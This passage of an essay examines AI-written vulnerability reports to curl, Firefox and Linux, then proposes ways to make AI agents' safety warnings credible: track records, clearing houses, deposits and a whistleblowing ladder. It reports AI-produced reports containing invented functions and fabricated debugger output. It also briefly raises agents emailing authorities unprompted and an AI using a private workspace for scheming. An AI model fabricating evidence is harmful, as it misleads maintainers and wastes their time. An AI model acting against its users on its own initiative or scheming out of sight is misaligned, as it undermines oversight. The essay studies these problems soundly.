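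A software maintainer can't dismiss a stranger as easily as the building safety manager can, because the reporter can publish the flaw. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can also appeal and get one from somebody else (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

### The invented flaws of 2025

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over US$100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports, or about one in six, were right. Stenberg writes in *Category Archives* that the share fell below 5% in 2025. By early 2026 he put it at one in 20 or 30.

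*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one of the false reports, which arrived in May 2025. It claimed that curl could be attacked in a new way through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included setup instructions, code demonstrating the attack and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. But the supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl. As Stenberg (2026) told an audience of engineers in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the debugger session was fake, including the crash and memory contents it displayed.

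Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on this report because he was still inexperienced with such fakes. The technical detail made it look convincing, but a language model can write debugger output as easily as a description. Searching curl's code for the function's name would probably have shown within a minute that the report was fake.

Some AI-assisted reports were good even then. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by people using AI tools. A week later, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve submissions on HackerOne that week, none of them confirmed. A rule against AI-assisted findings would have saved the team a lot of work but discarded those three findings.

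### Declarations, bans, shaming and money

Stenberg first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then the admissions stopped. The question probably failed because admitting AI use made the team more suspicious, and reporters could lie without consequence.

He also banned people who sent invented reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them worked to some degree, presumably more on people who used their real names.

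At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports. It had offered between US$500 and US$10,000 depending on severity, and Stenberg thought the top prize explained why so many reporters called their findings critical. He decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because it would deter some who had found real flaws.

At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the website that hosts its code. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the payments might not make much difference. By 25 February the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", but in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether this was partly because people hadn't yet found the new address. GitHub was also unsuitable because, among other problems, the team could not publish invalid reports there or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the comments. On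 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments.

### The reversal

The reports soon came back, but most of them were now good. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), the volume was about double the 2025 rate and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, such as its wording and level of detail. A new report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

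The number of correct warnings rose even faster than these percentages. In September 2025 the team received three or four reports a week. If 5% were correct, it would have confirmed a vulnerability about every six weeks, compared with one every five or six days at the April 2026 rates.

Many of the other reports, about 43% of curl's total in 2026, described real bugs that an attacker could not exploit. Counting these, well over half of all reports identified a real fault.

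### Why the reports improved

Within a few months, AI models got better, the payments stopped and the reporting platform changed twice. The platform changes are the least convincing explanation for why the reports improved, because both the invented reports in 2025 and the good ones from March 2026 came through HackerOne. The changes could at most help to explain the quiet February in between.

Ending the payments may well have helped. People hoping for US$10,000 can gain by sending many unchecked claims, because they lose almost nothing if a claim is false. But payments alone can't explain the increase in reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw nothing comparable. And if money had been the main motive, ending the payments should have reduced the number of reports, but it doubled.

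Improvements in models and tools explain the evidence from other projects better than a change in payments does. In an informal poll, programmers from 28 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Programmers who hadn't seen it may not have answered, but it is unlikely that all 28 projects had changed their payments that winter.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Copilot or Culprit?*. They used AI models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 bug reports sent to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. About 3,000 showed AI involvement. Among those that maintainers had accepted or rejected, the share that was valid rose by almost five percentage points per quarter after the researchers controlled for differences between projects. Most were ordinary bug reports, for which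 projects seldom pay.

Maintainers had not reached a verdict on 52% of the AI-involved reports from 2026, up from 43% in 2024. If many of the undecided reports are false, the improvement is smaller than it appears.

Curl's records aren't enough to separate the effect of better models from the effect of ending payments. Reporters rarely name the model they used, and nobody knows which reporters stopped when the payments ended. Both causes may also have acted together, if people who only wanted money left just as security researchers got better tools. Separating the effects would have required ending payments at randomly chosen projects and continuing them at others, much as Duflo and her colleagues did with auditors' pay.

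### Three AI reviews of curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg the results in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) found the word "confirmed" amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, his team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Mythos also found about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real.

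Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer flaws to find. The single confirmed vulnerability therefore reflects the state of curl's code as much as the model's ability.

Two later reviews had similar results. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing curl in cooperation with OpenAI (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software, which curl had joined, sent 45 claims in one email (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

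| Review | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 | Bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms |
| Anthropic's scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 bugs, 3 harmless findings, 1 completely wrong |

Of the scanner's findings, 11% were vulnerabilities, and 91% were either vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs. The team had recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, so the 11% can't be compared directly with the 15–16% from April. The one claim that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

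These three reviews had curl's agreement or came from a known firm, but the most serious warning of the year was unsolicited. On 15 September, before curl had joined the scanning service, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. She sent the team a complete software environment where they could see the flaw occur, and they confirmed it within hours. An attack would have been very difficult in practice, but the flaw was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

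### Firefox and Linux

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a similar experience on a larger scale. Early in 2026, Anthropic sent it 112 reports in two weeks, which led to more than 100 fixes, 22 of them for security flaws (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)). Mozilla then built its own system for searching the code with AI. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos had found 271 of them, and outside reporters had found 41.

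According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the 271 bugs were high severity, whereas almost all of curl's were low or medium. The two projects' ratings aren't comparable, though, because Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high without checking whether an attacker could use them, which leaves more time to find and fix other bugs.

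The Linux kernel's security list also received more reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who works on the list, said it had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to about ten a week, as invented ones arrived, and then to five to ten a day in 2026. He said most of the recent reports were correct, and that the list now received duplicates every day because different people were finding the same bug with similar tools.

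If several researchers can find a bug on the same day, an attacker with the same tools probably can too, so keeping it secret protects users less. Under the kernel's rules, reporters should now treat any bug they found with AI as already public, but withhold the code that triggers it unless a maintainer asks for it.

### Too many correct reports

Curl's maintainers can't discard AI-written reports the way a hospital switches off useless alerts to reduce alert fatigue, because the reports are mostly right. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed. He also says good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, often hours or days each. By May he was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife had become worried about him.

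In July curl accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers were delighted. No emergency came up, but that doesn't show the pause was safe, because an attacker who found a flaw that month would have had good reason to keep it secret. Stenberg wrote that it was too early to know, though he would be surprised if anything had gone wrong.

The reports resumed in August, and in one week of October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took three hours, handling them would take nearly four people working full time. From 26 October curl therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that anyone could help to assess and fix them. Reports of high and critical flaws remain private because attackers can read public reports. The policy depends on reporters rating severity correctly, but Stenberg says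 they almost never understate a flaw.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, had the same problem and stopped accepting new submissions in March. HackerOne explained that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).

### A flaw that recipients can reproduce

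Maintainers have most reason to believe a stranger who sends a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that makes the flaw appear. If a maintainer runs the code and her own copy of curl crashes, the sender can't have made up the crash. She doesn't need to know who the sender is, or whether it is a person. The May 2025 report only appeared to contain this kind of evidence, because its debugger output was text supplied by someone other than the maintainers.

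Liu and colleagues found that AI-involved reports contained more of the information maintainers need than other reports from the same project and quarter, but were no more likely to be valid. A well-organised report used to suggest that its writer had taken care, but it is a much weaker sign of that now that AI can organise reports. Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference to validity. Using AI to reproduce the bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds of validity, which would raise a 50% chance to about 69%. Part of that increase may be because reporters who reproduce bugs are also more careful in other ways.

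AI-written reproducers can be wrong. In a small sample, maintainers rejected 24% of the reproducers that reporters disclosed as AI-written, compared with 5% of others. Liu and colleagues then reported 53 bugs that AI had found, following their own advice to check each one and remain available for questions. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14.

Many projects now insist on evidence of this kind. Under the Linux kernel's rules, a bug nobody can reproduce is by definition not a security bug. This is logically too strict, since some flaws appear only under rare conditions, but it is a practical way to ration the maintainers' time. The rules also bar programs without readable source code, so that maintainers can see what a stranger's program will do before they run it. Google wants short reports that contain little besides a reproducer, according to Security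 Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, asks reporters to check their findings by hand and send screenshots (heise's *Due to AI*). Screenshots are weaker evidence because they are about as easy to fake as debugger output.

A reproducer proves that a bug exists, but not that it is serious. Anthropic's scanner supplied reproducers with its 45 findings, and the team still judged most of the findings to be ordinary bugs. AI models often find strange combinations of settings that no real user would choose. Judging whether such a combination is dangerous requires someone who knows how people use the program, and maintainers now spend most of their time on this. Reporters can help by writing a short summary in their own words, stating the affected version and answering questions promptly.

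### Dams, hospitals and scaffolding

A maintainer can crash a copy of curl repeatedly without hurting anyone. Users run the same program, so one successful test can confirm a reported bug for millions of machines.

Engineers can't make a copy of a dam to test. The most direct way to find out whether its tailings would liquefy is to disturb them until they do, which could destroy the dam and the town below it, so engineers have to rely on samples and calculations, as they did at Brumadinho.

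Hospitals can't test a sepsis warning directly either, because doctors would have to withhold treatment and see whether the patient got worse. If they treat her and she recovers, they may never learn whether the alert was right. Blood tests help, but they take time and don't always give a clear answer.

Scaffold netting is easier to test than a dam because a laboratory can safely burn a piece of it, but a burn test is still slower and more expensive than running a program.

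Warnings are also easier for software maintainers to act on. A maintainer who isn't sure whether a bug is dangerous can usually just fix it, often with a few lines of code. Replacing the netting on a whole building is far more expensive, and a mining company can't rebuild a dam every time an outsider questions its safety.

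## What would make an AI warning credible and usable

The building safety manager can't test a stranger's claim as easily as curl's maintainers can, so an AI agent has to make its warning easy to check in some other way. The housing authority also needs rules that get someone to check it. Other industries already use many of the possible remedies, but nobody appears to have tested them on AI warnings about physical dangers.

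### Rewriting the netting email

The email in the netting example might have read:

> Subject: Urgent fire hazard
>
> The netting on the upper floors of your building is probably flammable. Its weave does not match the product in your purchase records. Your certificate is unreliable and lives are at risk. Please investigate immediately.

The manager could close this in a minute by looking up the certificate. Suppose that the agent belongs to a tenants' federation and had written this instead:

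> Subject: Does your fire test cover the netting bought in July? (floors 16–18, east side)\
> Your purchase records list 40 replacement sheets of netting, bought on 14 July. A fire test from before that date does not cover them unless they came from the lot the laboratory sampled. Tenants' photographs from 2 and 9 September show netting with a diamond weave on floors 16 to 18, east side, but the product in your original order has a square weave. The quickest check is to compare the lot number on the July delivery note with the one on your test report. A laboratory test of six pieces cut from those floors would show whether the netting burns. I think there is about a 20% chance that it would fail. I have sent 40 warnings like this since January. Owners have tested 30 of the sites, and the netting failed at 6. The other 10 owners have not replied. The federation publishes the full list. I have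 not seen your test report, and I cannot tell from a photograph whether netting is fire-resistant. The July sheets may be a different product that also meets the standard. I am an AI agent run by the tenants' federation. Grace Ho, a surveyor there, has checked the documents and will answer questions by phone. I have written only to you. My model and version are at the end, with links to the photographs and both purchase records.

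The weak email was a general criticism of the certificate, so rereading the certificate seemed to answer it. In the new email, the sender accepts that the March test may have been perfectly good and asks about 40 sheets that arrived four months later, so the manager can't answer without looking at something new.

Half the evidence is in the authority's own purchase records, which she can check without trusting the agent. The photographs are weaker evidence because they are easy to fabricate. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes AI-generated security reports that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence. The email therefore links to the tenants' original posts and names the floors, so she can ask the tenants or go and look.

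A usable warning also suggests a check that takes minutes and a slower one that would settle the matter. The agent can't be expected to do the slower check itself. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) describe in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* how the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required attacking the system. Similarly, an authority that demanded a burnt sample from every outsider would be asking them to trespass on the scaffold to get it.

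From the 20% probability, the manager knows that the agent expects to be wrong four times out of five, so she won't feel misled if the result is clean. She shouldn't use the 20% as a likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because it already includes the agent's guess about how common flammable netting is. From the list of unknowns, she can see which gaps she can fill herself, starting with the test report.

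The manager can question Grace Ho, who would be embarrassed by a careless claim. Naming the model would help the manager recognise when ten emails repeat one model's mistake. Writing once, to the person who can order a test, keeps the message from arriving as five referrals from five departments. If she never replies, the federation could write once to the building regulator, which has its own power to act.

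Most of these changes rest on argument, and a dishonest sender could imitate all of them:

| Change | Evidence so far | How a sender could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the gap in the certificate | Argued, from Bayes' rule | Invent lot numbers or dates, though the authority's own file would expose them |
| Gives evidence and a test | Partly tested: software reports were more often valid when reporters had used AI to reproduce the bug | Fake the photographs |
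| Gives a probability and a record | Argued; some security platforms already restrict senders with poor records | Leave out failures, or start again under a new name |
| Lists the unknowns | Argued | Add stock caveats that fit any building |
| Names the model and a person | Argued; curl's question about AI use soon stopped getting honest answers | Use the name of someone who never read the message |
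| Goes once to one office | Partly tested: clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats | Run fifty agents that each write once |

### Keeping score

A track record is the hardest of these to fake if someone other than the sender keeps it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) proposes a minimum set of figures for AI-assisted security findings, including how many reports the sender submitted, how many the recipient accepted and how severe the flaws were. Without the number submitted, an agent could report its successes and leave out the rest.

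Even an honest record is less precise than it looks. Six failures at 30 tested sites are consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 37%. The 10 owners who didn't reply add more doubt, because the agent could have been right as little as 15% of the time if all of those warnings were wrong, or as much as 40% if they were all right.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to judge stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a correct warning as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. On its 30 tested warnings, the agent scores 0.16 if it said 20% each time, but would have scored 0.65 if it had said 90%, with the same number of correct warnings. The score therefore penalises exaggeration, which a count of correct warnings doesn't.

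An agent could still get an excellent score without helping anyone. If 2% of buildings have flammable netting, an agent that warned every building of a 2% risk would score about 0.02. Recipients therefore also need to see what share of the agent's warnings were correct, which in this case would be about 2%.

### Rules for the recipient

A credible email achieves little if it sits in a shared inbox. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors and other users of radioactive material, accepts allegations from plant workers, anonymous senders and others. It defines an allegation as a claim "the validity of which has not been established", so a sender does not have to prove the claim first. Under NRC rules, the chairperson of a review board makes the final decision about what to do. In 2002 the NRC aimed to close 70% of technical allegations within 150 days, 90% within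 180 and all within 360, and to send the sender an interim letter if the review took longer than six months.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024. Over five years, the agency confirmed about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. Many of the concerns were about discrimination or fear of speaking up, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates for technical warnings. But a nuclear regulator evidently finds it worthwhile to investigate claims that are right about as often as the careful sender's.

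The NRC's figures show that its rules are workable, but not that they prevent accidents, because nobody has compared the NRC with a regulator that doesn't give each case an owner and a deadline. The NRC's deadlines would also be far too long for scaffolding. The housing authority might instead allow two working days to compare lot numbers and two weeks to get a laboratory result.

Staff can meet any deadline by closing difficult cases early. One safeguard is a rule against closing a complaint about a certificate by citing that certificate. Staff could still close the complaint for other reasons, such as the scaffold coming down tomorrow, but to call the claim wrong they would need new evidence, such as a matching lot number or a call to the laboratory. The case for this rule rests on reasoning alone. The report would read the same whether or not the complaint was correct, so rereading it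 can't help staff decide. A mischievous sender could allege that every certificate in the building is forged, but one phone call can deal with all the allegations about the same report.

Spot tests have better evidence behind them, since they were part of the reform that removed most false passes in Gujarat. The authority could check its own decisions by spot-testing netting at sites where staff had closed a warning without a test. If 3% of those warnings were right, 50 such tests would have a 78% chance of finding at least one dangerous site. The staff who closed the cases shouldn't choose the sites, and contractors shouldn't know the date.

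When an organization closes a case, it should state in writing whether it checked the claim and found it wrong or did not check it. Hong Kong's Labour Department used "not justified" for complaints that it had failed to confirm. When the NRC closes a case, it writes to tell the sender what it did and whether it confirmed the concern. It also publishes lists, updated monthly, of open allegations, confirmed allegations, and those that led to regulatory action. A housing authority that published similar figures would find it harder to close every warning without reading it, though it could still make the figures look better by calling minor repairs "confirmed".

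Feedback also lets senders improve, but it can teach dishonest ones how to get past the screening. Email providers have seen spammers adapt to a new filter in as little as two hours. The authority can avoid most of this risk by telling senders the result of the check and what information was missing, without revealing how it ranks messages.

### Clearing houses

A single housing authority may receive too few AI warnings to learn which senders are reliable. A clearing house would receive far more, because it would collect reports from many senders and pass them to whoever can act, as one in aviation has done for fifty years.

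In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration asked NASA to run such a system, because NASA had no power to punish pilots.

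NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the agency's aviation safety reporting system has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976. Specialists read each one and remove anything that could identify the sender. When a report suggests a hazard, they alert an organization that can fix it. They have sent about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, they received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts.

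Unusually, NASA has also counted the replies to its alerts. From 2006 to 2015 it sent 2,212 alerts and received responses to 42% of them (NASA, 2016). In 27% of responses, the recipient said it had acted because of the alert, and in another 11% it said it had started to (NASA, 2013). If those shares held for the whole decade, about one alert in six led to action, by the recipients' own account. Some recipients who didn't reply may also have acted. Reports also contributed to rule changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit, but NASA admits that prevented accidents can't be counted.

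The scheme differs from a clearing house for AI warnings in two ways. Nearly all its reports come from pilots, controllers and other people who were there. It also doesn't investigate whether the reports are true, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* makes clear, and leaves that to the recipients. That works when a pilot has little reason to invent a near miss. It would work badly for AI agents that can quickly write large numbers of plausible reports.

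Reports of child sexual abuse are a closer comparison, and they show that a correct warning can still be useless to the person who receives it. American technology companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Software detects much of the material. According to NCMEC figures in the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million reports in 2025, and the police could act on none of them because they contained no location or suspect. The reports were apparently not false alarms. All 380,000 that Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 were automatic matches to images already known to be illegal, according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre.

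Feedback from NCMEC helped X.AI improve its reports, more than 90% of which were also unusable at first. After NCMEC's staff visited the company and then complained to X Corp., X.AI resubmitted every past report with fuller information, including locations. Amazon's representative said that its systems were deliberately designed not to collect the missing details, so feedback alone could not have supplied them.

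NCMEC also lets large platforms "bundle" reports that stem from one event, such as an image that thousands of people share. Souras told Congress on the centre's behalf that a bundle keeps the details of every user and incident while reducing the number of reports the police have to open. A clearing house could bundle AI warnings that rely on the same photograph or come from the same model, which would make it harder to mistake them for independent evidence.

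Checking warnings before forwarding them could save a lot of money. Suppose that agents send a clearing house 1,000 warnings about netting and 50 are right. Its staff spend HK$1,000 on each, comparing photographs with public records, and forward 45 of the correct warnings and 95 of the false ones. Correct warnings make up 32% of those forwarded, compared with 5% of those received. Building owners then pay for 140 laboratory tests instead of 1,000, saving HK$17.2 million, or HK$16.2 million after the clearing house's costs. Dropping the other 5 correct warnings leads to about HK$6.75 million in losses, using the earlier figure of HK$1.35 million for each avoidable loss. The losses would cancel out the savings if the clearing house dropped about 12 of the 50 correct warnings.

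These figures are invented, and no clearing house of this kind has published results. Owners might treat its approval as another certificate and assume a building is safe if they hear nothing from it. Industry might also pay for it and gradually persuade it to forward fewer warnings. It could guard against both risks by publishing what it had and hadn't checked, and by testing a random sample of the warnings it dropped. But it can't give the organizations that receive its warnings more capacity to handle them. Meta noted in its reply to the Senate inquiry's chairman that in many countries, reports can come in faster than police can assess them.

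### When a deposit is worth paying

A deposit tries to make senders do the filtering themselves. The sender pays an amount *b*, loses it if the report is false, and gets it back with a net reward *r* if the report is true. If the sender thinks the report has a probability *p* of being right, the expected gain is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

This is zero or more only when

*p* ≥ *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*)

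In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen suggests a deposit of about US$100 for security reports. A reporter hoping for curl's old top reward of US$10,000 would then send any report with at least a 1% chance of earning it, so the deposit would barely restrain the people who called every bug critical. For a minor flaw worth US$500, a reporter would need a 17% chance to justify the same deposit.

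The result is much harsher for the netting. Suppose the authority asks for HK$500 and pays HK$500 for a correct warning:

| Report | Deposit | Net reward | Lowest chance at which sending pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical software flaw | US$100 | US$10,000 | 1% |
| Minor software flaw | US$100 | US$500 | 17% |
| Flammable netting, small reward | HK$500 | HK$500 | 50% |
| Flammable netting, no reward | HK$500 | 0 | 100% |

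The careful sender has a 20% chance of being right and would stay silent in both netting cases. Yet by the earlier figures, her warning is worth an average of HK$270,000 to the authority, minus HK$20,000 for the test. The authority would have to offer her a reward of at least four times the deposit to make sending it worthwhile. Without a reward, only a sender who was certain, or who cared enough about the tenants to lose money, would send a warning. A tenant living behind the netting might pay the deposit if she could afford it.

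Requiring a deposit with each warning silences honest senders whenever the danger is serious but hard to confirm from outside, which is when the authority most needs to hear from them. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging US$10 for each security report and paying US$20 for a real one. Reporters would need a 50% chance of being right to break even, and curl's reporters at the time were usually wrong.

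Refunds for honest mistakes solve much of the problem. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond", which a stranger posts before sending an email and the recipient may keep or return after reading it. The sender's expected loss is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. If the authority kept the HK$500 from only 5% of careful senders who turned out to be wrong, their expected loss on a false warning would be HK$25, and the chance of being right that they would need before sending a warning would fall from 50% to about 5%. If it kept the money from 90% of careless senders who turned out to be wrong, they would need a 47% chance. The deposit would punish carelessness more than uncertainty, provided that senders trusted the authority to tell the difference.

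Cantina, a platform for security reports, already works roughly like this. In its example of a US$100 deposit, it returns the money for a valid report and for one it rejects as out of scope. According to Cantina's *Deposits for bounty submissions*, a sender who exaggerates the severity of a flaw also loses the deposit. But the rules list "AI-generated" findings alongside "low-effort" ones as grounds for losing the deposit, so an AI agent might lose its money even if its report is careful.

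There is little evidence on how well deposits work. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which charging for emails made people send fewer and choose them more carefully, but recipients did not treat the payment as a sign that a message was valuable. Their own results are theoretical. In their model, recipients set the price too high when they can keep the money. Cohen worries about fake reward programmes that exist only to keep deposits. The temptation to set the price too high is stronger in safety, since a contractor with bad netting would want a deposit that nobody could afford. An independent clearing house should therefore set the amount, hold the money and decide on refunds.

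Oyama and colleagues examine what happens when rules of any kind make reporting more burdensome. In their example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. Attackers don't use the reporting platform, so the rules don't burden them, and they find more flaws before researchers do. The recipient spends less on handling reports, but benefits overall only if handling was expensive enough. If handling is free, the recipient loses 1.18 units when a successful attack costs 30 units and 11.01 when it costs 100. The loss is larger in the second case because every researcher leaves.

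The model contains no junk reports, so it omits the main benefit of such rules, and its amounts are illustrative. It is most useful for showing that a platform's statistics can improve while dangerous flaws go unreported, because the researchers who stay face fewer competitors and succeed more often. An authority that judged its deposit by the share of correct warnings could be misled in the same way. If the deposit saved HK$500,000 a year in checks but deterred one true warning worth HK$1.35 million, that share might well rise while the authority lost money.

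### Letting newcomers earn a record

An authority could ask for a verified identity instead of money. This would let it connect a new message to the sender's earlier ones and stop people from escaping a bad record by opening another account, as reporters banned by curl did. Some security programs already use researchers' records to limit submissions. Oyama and colleagues report that Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, went further and blocked researchers with no record from submitting.

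The Node.js rule would have stopped a first-time sender with an excellent finding. According to a reader's reply to Cohen, another platform, Sherlock, pays only researchers who have at least two valid reports and more than 20% of their submissions valid. The federation's agent would narrowly miss that threshold, because 6 of its 30 warnings were correct, which is exactly 20%. Immunefi's daily limit is gentler, because it still lets a newcomer report one real danger.

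Revealing a tenant's identity can also expose her to her landlord's anger. A clearing house could verify who she is, give the authority only a pseudonym, and attach her record to the pseudonym. An AI agent's identity would need to include its operator, since an operator could otherwise create a new agent for every warning. Someone could still borrow or buy an account with a good record, so the record should never replace checking the warning itself.

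### The reporting ladder

Some AI agents work inside an organization and see confidential documents. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that such an agent report its own organization through a ladder with three levels:

1. the organization's internal compliance office
2. an independent auditor
3. the regulator

Suppose the contractor's invoice-processing agent finds that the July netting has no fire retardant. It would normally tell the contractor's compliance office first. If people could die because of a delay, for instance because workers were welding beside the netting, it could go straight to the auditor or the regulator. If the compliance office did nothing within a set time, the case would go to the next level up.

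Before treating the report as whistleblowing, the system would screen it using the tests described earlier. It would then replace the agent's identity with a pseudonym, keep the real one in a vault that only designated investigators could open, and log each time they opened it. An agent that passed on secrets through any other channel would face a sanction. Slavkovik and colleagues want to prevent what they call "random snitching", in which agents email whichever authority or journalist seems suitable.

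The ladder is an untested sketch, and one of its screening tests could defeat its purpose. A claim fails that test if "high-reliability" evidence contradicts it. An organization might well put a laboratory certificate in that category, and the system would then reject every warning that a certificate was forged or covered the wrong netting. The rule needs an exception for evidence that the warning disputes.

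The first level is also weak when the organization is dishonest. If Prestige had run such a system at Wang Fuk Court, the agent's report would have shown its compliance office which invoice to hide. Making an independent copy of the evidence when the agent files its report would reduce this risk. Companies have little reason to build the ladder voluntarily, as Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge, because it costs money, could give hackers a way in, and gives outsiders information the company would rather keep private.

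*AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests giving agents a private workspace where they can record evidence without alerting a user who may be the wrongdoer. It concedes that an AI system with bad aims could use the same space for scheming, so the company's monitors would still need access. It also recommends acting on agents' reports as little as possible until tests show how reliable they are. That seems too cautious when a report leads only to an easy check, but it is sensible when it could end someone's career.

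The federation's agent has no secrets to protect and doesn't need the ladder's permission to write, but it should still publish only what the claim requires. For example, a photograph of netting may show the inside of a tenant's flat, which can be cropped out without weakening the claim.

### Rivals and floods

A contractor that lost the bid could use an agent to send false warnings about the winner. The authority can best protect against this by keeping its first response small. On the earlier figures, a careful sender's warning justifies cutting six pieces of netting from the scaffold to test, but not replacing the netting without a test. If the authority also keeps the warning private until the result arrives, a false warning leaves the winner with only a few holes in its netting.

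Repeated false warnings should count against the sender, but the authority should be slow to infer malice from them. A careful sender who is right one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong five times in a row. Evidence of a lie, such as an altered photograph, indicates malice much more strongly than a series of tests that find no problem, and would justify banning the operator and all its agents.

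A flood of honest warnings is harder to deal with. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports one estimate that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once, each taking two to eight hours to handle. At five hours each, 200 reports would occupy one person for about six months. Better-designed emails could make this worse, since an agent can produce a lot number, a probability and a list of unknowns for every building in the city. Recipients should therefore ignore the format and judge warnings only by what they can verify. GitHub asks for a working demonstration of each flaw and tells researchers that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones.

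Lawmakers could also cause a flood of warnings by accident. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government and face fines if they miss money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that when the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and the government can learn less even though it receives more reports. A law that punished AI developers whenever an agent noticed a danger and said nothing would probably have the same effect, because the safest policy for developers would be to forward every warning.

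A limit on unanswered warnings would have the opposite effect. If each operator could have only one unanswered warning with the authority at a time, an agent with twelve suspicions would have to send the strongest first. Because the other eleven might include a real danger, the limit should rise as the operator's record improves. It also shouldn't apply to claims that the authority can settle with a phone call.
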